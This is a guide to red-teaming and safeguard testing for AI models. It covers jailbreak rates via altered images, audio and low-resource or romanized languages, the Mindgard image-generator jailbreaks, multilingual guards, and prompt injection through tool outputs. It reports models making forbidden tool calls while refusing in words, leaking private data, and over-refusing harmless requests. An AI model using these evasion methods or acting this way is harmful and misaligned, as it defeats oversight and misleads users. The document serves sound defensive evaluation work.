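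The main test uses 300 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones of similar difficulty. Halden sends each request three times in each condition, in a new conversation with memory turned off, for a total of 4,800 responses. Halden can send the app and API requests at the same time, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A batch may take a day, so Halden sends half of the matching API requests when it submits the batch and half when the results come back. Any change to the model in between will appear in the record of versions.

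Halden then averages the three runs of each request and compares the routes request by request. It also measures the noise between runs by checking how often two runs on the same route disagree. Three runs are useful mainly for this check. In Klem and Peters's experiment, about a quarter of the judged results varied across three runs in the app, but analyzing each run separately gave the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons. They used 1,000 prompts for each measure, so results from a test with 300 would be less stable.

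Smaller tests can cover streaming and output formats. Halden repeats 100 of the harmful requests with streaming on and off, saving the text that reaches the user, and sends another 100 in the three output formats.

The full test would be expensive to run every week, so Halden picks 100 harmful requests to repeat weekly on all three routes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a similar public project that submits Wikipedia pages to AI services and charts how often each service flags them. The project switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a change in its chart at that point could reflect the new model. Halden marks every known update on its own chart to avoid this confusion.

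Suppose three of the 100 requests normally produce a harmful answer on each route. If Halden sets the alarm at ten harmful answers, chance alone will trigger it less than once in five years across the three routes. The weekly test would detect a rise to 15% about nineteen times in twenty, but a rise to 6% only about one time in twelve. So Halden also repeats the full test every quarter, and whenever the alarm goes off or the logs show a new model, guard or system prompt. A sudden fall in harmful answers is also worth checking, because the route may have stopped working or its guard may have started to block everything.

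## Testing images and speech

Many chat apps and APIs accept images and recordings as well as text. These carry information that a guard built for text never receives, so a tester has to check both whether the model still refuses harmful requests and whether the guard can detect the harm.

### How a model processes pictures and sound

A language model splits typed text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A separate neural network, called an image encoder, divides a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Another layer converts those lists to the format the model uses for words, so the model can process the picture and the text as one sequence. Sound works similarly, except that the audio encoder usually starts from a chart of how much energy the recording has at each pitch over time.

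The typed word "poison" and a photo of the same word on a label produce different numbers inside the model. A model whose safety training examples were mostly typed may read the label correctly and still not refuse, a failure called mismatched generalization.

A more basic limitation of a text guard is that it receives only the typed part of a request. Words inside a picture don't reach it unless other software extracts them first. Even then, the guard can miss a meaning that depends on the picture. Someone might upload a photo of an illegal drug and type "How do I make more of this?" The question is harmless by itself, and the photo could come from a news report, but together they are a request for instructions to make the drug.

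For speech, the developer can give the guard a transcript. A transcript keeps the main speaker's words but loses tone of voice, clues to the speaker's age and background sounds. It may also leave out a second voice in the audio the model receives. In apps that send the model only the transcript, the model doesn't get this information either.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) reported that models with a 0% attack success rate in text could fail on about three-quarters of the same requests when they were presented as altered pictures or recordings. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text.

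Kumar and colleagues used 190 harmful requests: 100 about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 30 about child sexual exploitation, and 60 about other harms, such as drugs and hate speech. They prepared each request in ten forms, making 1,900 prompts. One form was typed text. In three others, the harmful words appeared in a picture as a list, in pieces spread over several smaller pictures, or as a phrase that the typed text referred to with a placeholder. In the other six, a synthetic voice read the request, either plainly or with changes to the recording, such as an echo or a different pitch.

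The picture attacks worked best against Meta's Llama 4 models, where splitting up the harmful words succeeded with up to 89% of the weapons requests. Attacks on GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V had peak success rates of 17–24%. The researchers had left out kinds of picture that worked poorly against these models, so the results are weak evidence about pictures in general.

Requests in the plain synthetic voice rarely got harmful answers, except those about weapons, which succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-4o-Audio and 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding an echo raised GPT-4o-Audio's figure to 74%. This is the most informative comparison in the study because only the sound changed. With 100 requests, a 49-point rise is far too large to be chance.

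The comparison with text is much weaker. GPT-4o's 0% in text came from a version released in August 2024 and its 74% from an audio preview released that October, so the model changed along with the input. For the Gemini models, *Beyond Text* gives results for recordings but not for text. It also describes Llama 4 as robust to audio and Gemini as resistant to pictures, although the researchers tested Llama 4 only with pictures and Gemini only with recordings.

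VoxSafeBench has proper matched pairs because the researchers sent the same harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and background noise. They also tested jailbreaks in a single message and over several messages. The table shows the percentage of English requests that each model version refused, for six of the eight tested. GPT-4o-Audio has no text results because it didn't support text-only input.

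| Model | Plain request: text | Plain request: clean speech | Single-message jailbreak: text | Single-message jailbreak: speech | Multi-message jailbreak: text | Multi-message jailbreak: speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| Mimo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 22.5 | 45.6 | 7.5 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | – | 20.2 | – | 9.2 |
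| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Speaking a plain request instead of typing it lowered refusals by less than one point in the worst case, and raised them by almost ten points for Gemini 3 Pro. Varying the speakers and background noise made almost no further difference in English. Jailbreaks had a far larger effect in both text and speech, and most models refused single-message jailbreaks more often in speech. The researchers noticed that models tended to give long, detailed unsafe answers to typed jailbreaks but short refusals to spoken ones. Some of those refusals may have occurred because the model couldn't follow a long spoken scenario.

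Two models refused fewer spoken single-message jailbreaks in their reasoning versions than in their standard versions. The refusal rate dropped from 45.6% to 23.6% for Mimo-Audio and from 44.2% to 30.9% for Qwen3-Omni.

The two studies agree on ordinary harms in plain speech. The highest audio figures in *Beyond Text* come from weapons requests in altered recordings, and VoxSafeBench covers neither weapons requests nor altered recordings well. Its 20 harm categories include conventional weapons but don't list chemical or biological ones, and its varied speech imitates ordinary conditions, without echoes or shifts in pitch. Most alterations in *Beyond Text* succeeded with fewer than 10% of the requests about general harms, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 19 of the 30 child exploitation requests (63%) when the speed of the voice changed. That is a serious failure, even in such a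 small sample.

The wording of the requests also differs. The software that generated the weapons requests for *Beyond Text* can present them as fiction or role play, so even the plain recordings may have contained jailbreaks. VoxSafeBench reports results for plain requests and jailbreaks separately.

Differences in scoring probably explain less. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to count harmful answers and VoxSafeBench used DeepSeek-V3 to count refusals, but both usually counted harmful instructions with a warning as failures. Across the text and picture tests, Llama 4 Scout gave 305 harmful answers to 760 prompts, and 155 of those answers were instructions with a warning. Accepting answers with warnings would have cut its failure rate from 40% to 20%.

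A tester could send one model version 100 weapons requests and 100 requests about general harms, each as text, plain speech and speech with an echo. Comparing the 600 responses would help show whether the topic, the distortion or speech itself causes the problem. Asking the model to transcribe the recordings in separate conversations would show whether it recognized the words.

Neither study tested video, which adds the problem of choosing which frames to process. Suppose a model samples one frame a second and its guard samples one every ten seconds. If harmful text stays on screen for three seconds, the model will always receive it, but the guard will receive it only about 30% of the time.

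### When plain speech exposes private data

Safeguards against harmful requests may carry over to speech even when other safeguards don't. VoxSafeBench also includes requests to repeat, format or save private data, such as account numbers and API keys, where a safe model would withhold the data. In English and Chinese combined, Gemini 3 Pro disclosed the data in 24% of text requests and 78% of clean speech requests. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 69% and 90%. The open models disclosed slightly less in speech than in text.

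Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified private data in 98% of the English recordings when asked directly, but disclosed 89% of the data when asked to work with it. The disclosures were therefore not due to a failure to recognise private data, and a developer who tested only recognition would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

### Risks that only the sound reveals

In the second part of VoxSafeBench, the words are harmless and only the sound gives a reason for caution. In some recordings, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. In others, an adult asks about graphic horror films while a child is audible in the background. The researchers reminded the models that the speaker and background might matter, so the models could perform worse in ordinary use, without that reminder.

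A response counted as safe only if it mentioned the cue and then warned the user, declined to answer or redirected them, so vague caution didn't count. Kimi-Audio, for example, directly answered only 17.5% of the questions from angry speakers, but it acknowledged the anger in just 1.3% of its responses. GPT-4o-Audio answered every child's question as if an adult had asked it.

To find out why models failed, the researchers asked them directly about each cue, such as whether the speaker was a child. They also tested requests that stated the cue in words. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the best overall score on the benchmark.

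| Cue | Identified it when asked | Responded safely to the sound | Responded safely to the written cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

Gemini usually recognised a child's voice, and it usually responded safely when told in writing that the speaker was a child. But it often failed to take the child's voice into account when answering. It had more trouble recognising anger and often ignored it even when told about it in writing, so better recognition alone wouldn't have fixed that problem. Mimo-Audio identified only 1% of the children's voices.

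Most recordings used synthetic speech. When three adults recorded the scripts for some of the tests, average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. Their recordings didn't include children's voices or slurred speech, so it is less certain that the results for those cues hold for real speakers.

A recording can also contain two requests at once. In one test, a speaker asked for something harmless while another voice in the background asked for something harmful. Models responded unsafely to 5–15% of these recordings. Depending on the model, 47–82% of the unsafe responses were to background requests that the model handled safely when it heard them alone. In those cases the overlap evidently weakened the safeguard, though each model's percentage is based on only 27 to 77 unsafe responses.

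A transcript may not show who is asking, either. Wang and colleagues had one person tell a model a secret, then had either that person or someone else ask for it. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it still revealed the secret to the wrong person about 36% of the time.

In another task, seven model versions judged whether recordings were suitable. They correctly rejected 46.9% of the recordings with sexual sounds in the background and correctly accepted 90.8% of matching recordings with harmless background sounds.

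### Image generators and harmless-looking prompts

Harmless-looking text can make an image generator produce a prohibited picture. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had used such a prompt to make ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. The company had slightly changed a popular prompt that was meant to be funny, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reported that some of the images showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but the researchers then found other ways to get past them.

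Malwarebytes, a computer security company, noted that OpenAI's documentation describes text classifiers that check a request before the image is generated and a reasoning model that checks the result before the user sees it. Neither stopped Mindgard's prompt. The text classifiers had little to detect, because the prompt didn't ask for sex or violence. The reasoning model should have had a better chance, since it could examine the images. Outsiders can't tell whether it wrongly approved them or didn't run.

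Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard then found the same prompt worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's model. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that it could eventually work after enough attempts. Both accounts can be true, since a prompt that works 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. The published accounts give no success rates, so they show that the filters can fail but not how often. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Grok's terms of service warn that some prompts may lead to sexual or violent output.

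New features can also change what an image filter has to check. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 states that the core safeguards have the same foundations as version 1.5's, with some additions. But the new version's thinking mode can search the web, turn a basic prompt into a more detailed plan and generate several images from one request. A tester should therefore save both the user's prompt and the final instructions that the image model receives, and confirm that the output filter checks every image.

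### Comparing the defences

A developer can screen the words in a recording or picture, have a guard model check the recording or picture itself, or screen the main model's output.

| Defence | Catches | Misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text guard on transcripts and words extracted from pictures | Harmful words that the software can recognise | Tone, speaker, background sounds and the rest of the picture | An extra processing step and recognition errors |
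| Guard that takes pictures or sound directly | Meaning that depends on both text and picture, and sounds it has learned to recognise | Cues it detects poorly and unfamiliar distortions | More computing power, and labelled pictures or recordings for training |
| Guard on outputs | Harmful answers or images, whatever form the request took | Answers that are unsafe only for a particular user | Delay, and a separate guard for each type of output |

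Screening transcripts lets a developer reuse an existing text guard. It could work well against altered recordings, because adding an echo doesn't change the words, so a good transcript would still contain the plain request. Kumar and colleagues suggest comparing the model's response to a recording with its response to the transcript, and treating a difference as a possible sign of manipulation. They also suggest cleaning up the sound before the model processes it, but they hadn't tested either defence. The comparison could multiply the computing needed, so they propose using it only for high-risk content.

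Transcripts may be less accurate for some speakers, so a text guard would have to work with more errors for those groups. VoxSafeBench discarded synthetic recordings from its test if speech recognition software got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips with African English accents and 6.8% of those with Indian English accents, compared with 1.4–5.3% across varieties of Chinese. Blocking unclear recordings could shut out people with speech disabilities or less common dialects.

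Attackers can also make harmful words in a picture harder to extract by splitting them across smaller pictures. This technique was developed to get past a text detector in GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Kumar and colleagues report that it raised the attack success rate from 36% to 70%. Developers testing a text detector should include split words, since a test with only complete words would probably overstate how well the detector works.

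VoxSafeBench provides some indirect evidence about guards that check audio, because it tested whether models could identify unsafe requests as well as how they answered them. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 80% of the spoken single-message jailbreaks in English as unsafe, but refused only 29% when it had to respond. A second copy of the model, used only as a guard, might therefore catch many requests that the first would answer. GPT-4o-Audio would have been a poor guard, since it labelled only 25% as unsafe. All the requests in that test were unsafe, so the results don't show how many harmless ones either model would block.

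Giving a guard direct access to the audio is also of limited use if it doesn't recognise the sounds. When asked about sexual sounds in the background, no model identified them in more than 55.5% of recordings, compared with 97.5% for people, so a guard built on one of these models could miss almost half of them.

For some cues, a developer could use a small detector that adds a sentence such as "The speaker is a child" to the request. In the two tests, Gemini recognised 83% of children's voices and responded safely to 85% of the written warnings. If the detector and the model matched those rates, about 71% of children would get a safe response, up from 40%, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. The developer would also have to measure how often the detector mistakes adults for children, because those adults might be denied ordinary help.

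An output guard avoids many of these recognition problems when the answer is text, because it can read the answer however the request arrived. But it would probably allow the power-drill instructions, because they are suitable for an adult. It may also need the original picture to judge an answer such as "use the second bottle".

A guard that checks image outputs has to be able to read images, and people may need to review what it flags. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a tool that detects suspected child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. In an initial evaluation on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT, the tool cut the number needing human review by 48% compared with the previous system while finding nearly as many abuse images, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). The comparison does not show how many abuse images both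 systems missed.

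## Testing languages other than English

A user can change the form of a text request by writing it in another language. Early studies found the weakest safeguards in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training a model. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Bengali falls below that limit, although it has about 285 million native speakers. Other researchers define the term differently, so two studies of "low-resource languages" may cover quite different ones.

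### Why safety carries over unevenly

Mismatched generalization, described earlier, also applies to languages. The skills a model learned in English can make it useful in a language with little training text, but its tendency to refuse harmful requests may not carry over as well.

In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) taught an open Llama 3 model languages it didn't recognise, using only harmless material in either Newari, a language of Nepal, or one of two synthetic languages. They then sent each of five trained versions 100 harmful requests in English and in its new language. The models gave unsafe answers to 28–44 of the requests in English and 44–67 in the new language. For a version of GPT-4o, the figures were 7 and 31.

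Fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4 showed that training on harmless data can by itself weaken safeguards. The gap between the two languages within one trained model is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that refusal is partly tied to language. Some safety carried over, since the Llama models still responded safely to 30–53 of the 100 requests in their new languages.

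Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. The study of refusal directions described earlier found that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmfulness was still detectable in a model's internal activity, but the model often didn't refuse. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reported a weak connection between the patterns for requests in low-resource languages and the safety patterns for English, though its evidence is correlational.

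Models may comply with harmful requests in some languages because they don't recognize the harm, and in others because they recognize it but don't refuse. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The classifiers usually succeeded in languages such as Turkish and Hindi, even under conditions where the models often complied. For Yoruba and Zulu, they did little better than chance in the models' later layers. If the same holds for larger models, improving refusal in Hindi may mainly require linking existing recognition of harm to refusal, while Yoruba may need more training data about harm itself.

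### What researchers found in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. An attacker who tried all four of these translations would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. In each of the other eight languages, GPT-4 complied with no more than 14%.

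Two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong and Guarani, among its weakest languages, were unclear, often because it identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it.

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English and an average of 10.2% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had rates of 0.6% and 14.9%. GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 12.7%, close to the 13.3% that Yong and colleagues found with different requests. Adding a popular English jailbreak prompt had a larger effect than changing the language, raising GPT-4's rate to 28% in English and an average of 41% in the other languages.

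### How far the gap has closed

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of commercial models. The researchers sent the same 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages to 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, and collected 1.9 million responses. The configurations came from 16 base models, most of them run at several randomness settings. Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

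English was the least safe language for 22 of the configurations, including all 16 of Grok's and all four of DeepSeek's. Grok failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed that it hadn't understood the request, so this explains little of the difference. GPT models often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Open models vary too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) adapted 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages. Some versions were only translated, while others also replaced general terms with local groups, places or events. The table shows how often models complied with the harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones with similar wording.

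| Model | Complied: original English | Complied: translated | Complied: localised | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |

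Olmo would have ranked among the safest of these models in an English-only test, although it has the highest failure rate after translation. The results also depend on which requests are used. On a second set, Gemma complied more often after translation (3.2%) than in English (0.8%), the reverse of its result in the table.

Localised requests didn't get past safeguards more often than translated ones for most models, but they exposed different failures. In a comparison that kept the wording fixed, fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. A developer who tests only translations would therefore miss some failures, even where the average failure rate looks reassuring.

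Longer conversations remain a much bigger problem than single translated requests. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek's failure rate exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu. They compare their results with an 83% rate for Kiswahili in 2023, but that can't be the rate for single translated requests, since ChatGPT's average in low-resource languages was 14.9%. The improvement is therefore smaller than the comparison implies.

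When Marx and Dunaiski used multi-message conversations, failure rates were 53–84% in English, 60–78% in Afrikaans and 42–71% in Kiswahili. All the conversations had already worked as jailbreaks in English, so high rates are unsurprising. Still, the results show that a model can resist translated requests but fail badly in a translated conversation.

The gap also depends on the type of harm. Zhang and colleagues found that requests about theft, property crime and weapons were more likely than requests about discrimination to have an unusually large gap between languages. In the government-run test described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, two older open models' overall results in other languages were within about 10–15 percentage points of their English results. Protection outside English was weakest against jailbreaks, with only about half of responses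 in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best other language, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

Plain translation is thus a much less reliable attack on the commercial models in these tests than it was on GPT-4 in Zulu. But many of these models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and developers don't always publish non-English results for newer ones. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* says the company ran an abridged set of single-turn safety tests on Claude Opus 4.1, in English only.

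### Mixed languages and changed scripts

People often combine languages in one sentence, or type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters. Tests that use only standard translations do not cover either kind of input.

Ifebi and colleagues compared several ways of writing 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of the requests in standard Hindi, 48% after repeated machine translation and 99% when the Hindi was written in Latin letters. Aya, another open model, had corresponding rates of 14%, 51% and 98% in Korean. Mixing English with another language got harmful requests past Aya even where it was otherwise fairly robust. Its average failure rate was about 35% for full translations into the five lowest-resource languages, but 62% for requests that mixed English with Yoruba or Zulu.

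These rates probably overstate the harm, because the scoring counted every coherent response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a model misread Hindi written in Latin letters and wrote about something else, its response would have counted as a successful attack even though it helped no one. The models are also small and old, so the results are more useful for choosing what to test than for estimating risk in current products.

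*Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) points out that people can evade filters in Chinese by exploiting its characters, words that sound alike, and internet slang. A test translated from English will not contain these methods, because they have no English equivalent, so native speakers have to write test prompts that do. Translation software can also mishandle regional varieties. In the government-run test, it kept turning Cantonese into Mandarin and inserting simplified characters, though the intended readers in Hong Kong use traditional ones.

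A developer that uses language detection to choose a guard should also test the detector on romanized text, such as Hindi written in Latin letters. If the detector labels that text as English, the request may go to a guard that can't read it.

### Finding out which part failed

A poor result in another language can have three causes: the model doesn't refuse, the guard doesn't detect the harm, or the refusal works but the reply is of little use to the user. A tester can tell these apart by recording the model's answer before any filtering, the guard's verdict, and what reaches the user.

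Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, sends 300 harmful requests in English and in Swahili:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the model | 15 | 60 |
| Harmful answers blocked by the guard | 12 | 30 |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 3 (1%) | 30 (10%) |

The model and the guard are both weaker in Swahili than in English. If the model refused as often as in English but the guard still missed half of the harmful answers, about 2.5% of requests would succeed. If only the guard improved to its English level, 4% would succeed. Halden could not have calculated these figures from the 10% alone.

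A refusal can also harm the user if it offers no useful help. Someone who asks about self-harm in Farsi may get a refusal with no usable advice, and a test that only counts refusals would record this as a success. Annotators in the government-run test found that refusals in most languages included reasons or lawful alternatives, but the supporting information was better in English than in Farsi. Some replies in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili were gibberish, and models mixed languages when replying to prompts in every language except English and French.

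Testers therefore need to score harmfulness and usefulness separately. For a harmful request, the harmfulness score records whether the answer contains a usable step towards the harm, and the usefulness score records whether a refusal is clear, in the user's language and helpful where help is appropriate. For a harmless request, the usefulness score records whether the model answered the question properly.

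Models can also refuse too many harmless requests. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B complied with almost no harmful requests, but it refused 32% of the harmless requests in one set and 45% in the other. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts fluent in the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Safety training can increase excessive refusal. Training a smaller Olmo model on multilingual examples cut its compliance with harmful requests from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 2.7% to 28.4%. A further round of training lowered those refusals to 19.8%. Across the models the researchers trained, protection improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included.

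### Choosing languages

The number of users of each language is a good starting point because it shows who would suffer from poor protection. Halden can count requests by language in its logs, after checking that its language detector handles short and mixed-language messages. But attackers can use machine translation for languages they don't speak. In 2023, Google's translation service already covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents per 1,000 characters. So a language with very few users can still matter if the model writes it well.

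Halden could begin with a quick screen of 60 languages, sending 50 harmful and 50 harmless machine-translated requests in each, for a total of 6,000 responses. The harmless requests would test how well the model handles each language. Finding no failures in a language would not prove that the model is safe in it, because a model that fails on 2% of harmful requests would show no failures in a sample of 50 about one time in three.

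Full tests could then cover:

- the languages with the most users
- any language where the model is capable and the screen found failures
- languages tied to a particular risk, such as an election or a conflict
- the scripts, regional varieties and language mixtures that users commonly type

Halden should list the languages in which the model can't yet do the tasks, and screen them again with the next model. It should also report how many requests succeeded in at least one language, since an attacker can try several. In 2023, 27% of the requests that Deng and colleagues tested on GPT-4 succeeded in at least one of nine languages, although the average success rate across those languages was 6%.

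### Checking translations and judgements

Translations need a second check even when they look professional. Deng and colleagues used native speakers and aimed for a pass rate above 97%, but other native speakers who reviewed 945 of the translations for Zhang and colleagues found notable problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps between languages, but it accounted for some of the most extreme results.

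Marx and Dunaiski attribute much more to translation quality. When native speakers corrected the machine translations and continued the conversations themselves, the average success rate rose from 60% to 76%. But the speakers also adapted to the models' replies. Human testers raised the success rate in English by 15 points without any translation, which was more than the gain in isiXhosa, isiZulu or Kiswahili, so human persistence may explain much of the improvement. Success rates in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79% across testers, so one native speaker per language isn't enough for this kind of test.

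Native speakers also need to check the AI judge, even in widely used languages. In the government-run test, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it had accepted a response that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. Annotators also need guidance on local norms of politeness, because the models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi.

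These problems can combine in a single benchmark. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. However, the English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages used framings such as folklore or historical drama. The software also detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases such as "I can't", so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. With only 14 requests per language, the result is a poor estimate of the gap, but it is a reason to run a better test of these languages.

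### Translating first or using a multilingual guard

A developer can translate every request into English and screen it with an English guard, or use a guard that reads the original. Translation lets the developer reuse its best guard and apply one policy in every language. Broomfield and colleagues had some success with a related method, in which the model rewrote each input in plain English.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, compared the two approaches for abusive language in 17 languages. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the alternative was a classifier trained on a different kind of data, but in only three of seven languages when the classifier was trained on matching data. The advantage of translation grew with the quality of the translation and the amount of text available in the language, so it tends to help least where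 safeguards are often weakest. The experiment covered insults and hate speech. Requests for dangerous instructions may translate more reliably than these, or less.

Language models with safety training, when used as translators, also sometimes refused to translate abusive text, which leaves the guard with nothing to check. Training the model for translation reduced refusals but could make detection worse in low-resource languages. A developer needs a rule for handling refusals, such as sending the original text to a multilingual guard or holding the request for review.

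Multilingual guards avoid the translation step and can recognise local expressions if their training data includes them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. SEALGuard, built for Southeast Asian languages, improved on Llama Guard's defence success rate by 48%. LionGuard 2, trained on Singaporean English mixed with other languages, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Adding crudely translated training data made LionGuard 2 perform worse.

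Coverage of many languages is harder to verify. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained on 13 high-resource languages and intended to work in 100. *AprielGuard* (2025) found few good multilingual benchmarks, so it machine-translated English ones into eight languages. A guard can score well on translated benchmarks and still miss slang that English speakers don't use.

A multilingual guard is a better default than translation for most products because it adds less delay and keeps the original wording. Translation is worth adding for the most dangerous topics and for languages where a labelled sample shows that it catches more harmful requests. If the multilingual guard catches 80% of harmful requests and the translated check catches 70%, blocking anything either one flags would catch 94% if their misses were independent. They will probably miss some of the same requests, though, and their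 false alarms will add up, so the developer has to measure the combination on harmful and harmless text in each language.

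## Testing tool outputs and tool calls

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a company's database. The text a tool returns is another input to the model, and it may contain a prompt injection. Tool calls are another output, and they can delete a file or export personal data even when the model writes nothing harmful to the user.

A guard that reads only chat messages may check neither tool outputs nor tool calls. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 document about the company's tests of the model, gives the example of an e-mail whose hidden text tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. If a user asks for a summary of the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages and can still write an accurate summary. The guard then passes both the request and the reply because each is harmless.

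### Refusing in words but making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models refuse a request in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway. They built simulated workplaces in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each had four or five mock tools, seven harmful scenarios and planted personal data. Five scenarios used known jailbreak techniques, and two made the request plainly. The user named the tool to use in half of the runs and described only the goal in the other half.

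The researchers also varied the system prompt. A neutral version told the model to use its tools to help. A safety-reinforced version added that it should check whether each action was authorised and explain any refusal. A tool-encouraging version told it to call tools first and use all of them. Six models produced 13,533 usable runs on the harmful scenarios, each with one of four outcomes:

- no forbidden call
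- a refusal in words together with a forbidden call, which the researchers call a GAP
- a forbidden call and a reply containing the planted personal data
- a forbidden call with neither a refusal nor personal data in the reply

The test used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls because an AI judge could have misread them. The table shows how often each model avoided forbidden calls, and how often it refused but still made a forbidden call.

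| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety-reinforced | No forbidden call: tool-encouraging | Refused but called: neutral | Refused but called: safety-reinforced | Refused but called: tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
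| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, models refused in words but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs (about 5%), and every model did this at least once. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of those (79%). A monitor that treated a refusal as proof of safety would have misjudged those 211 runs.

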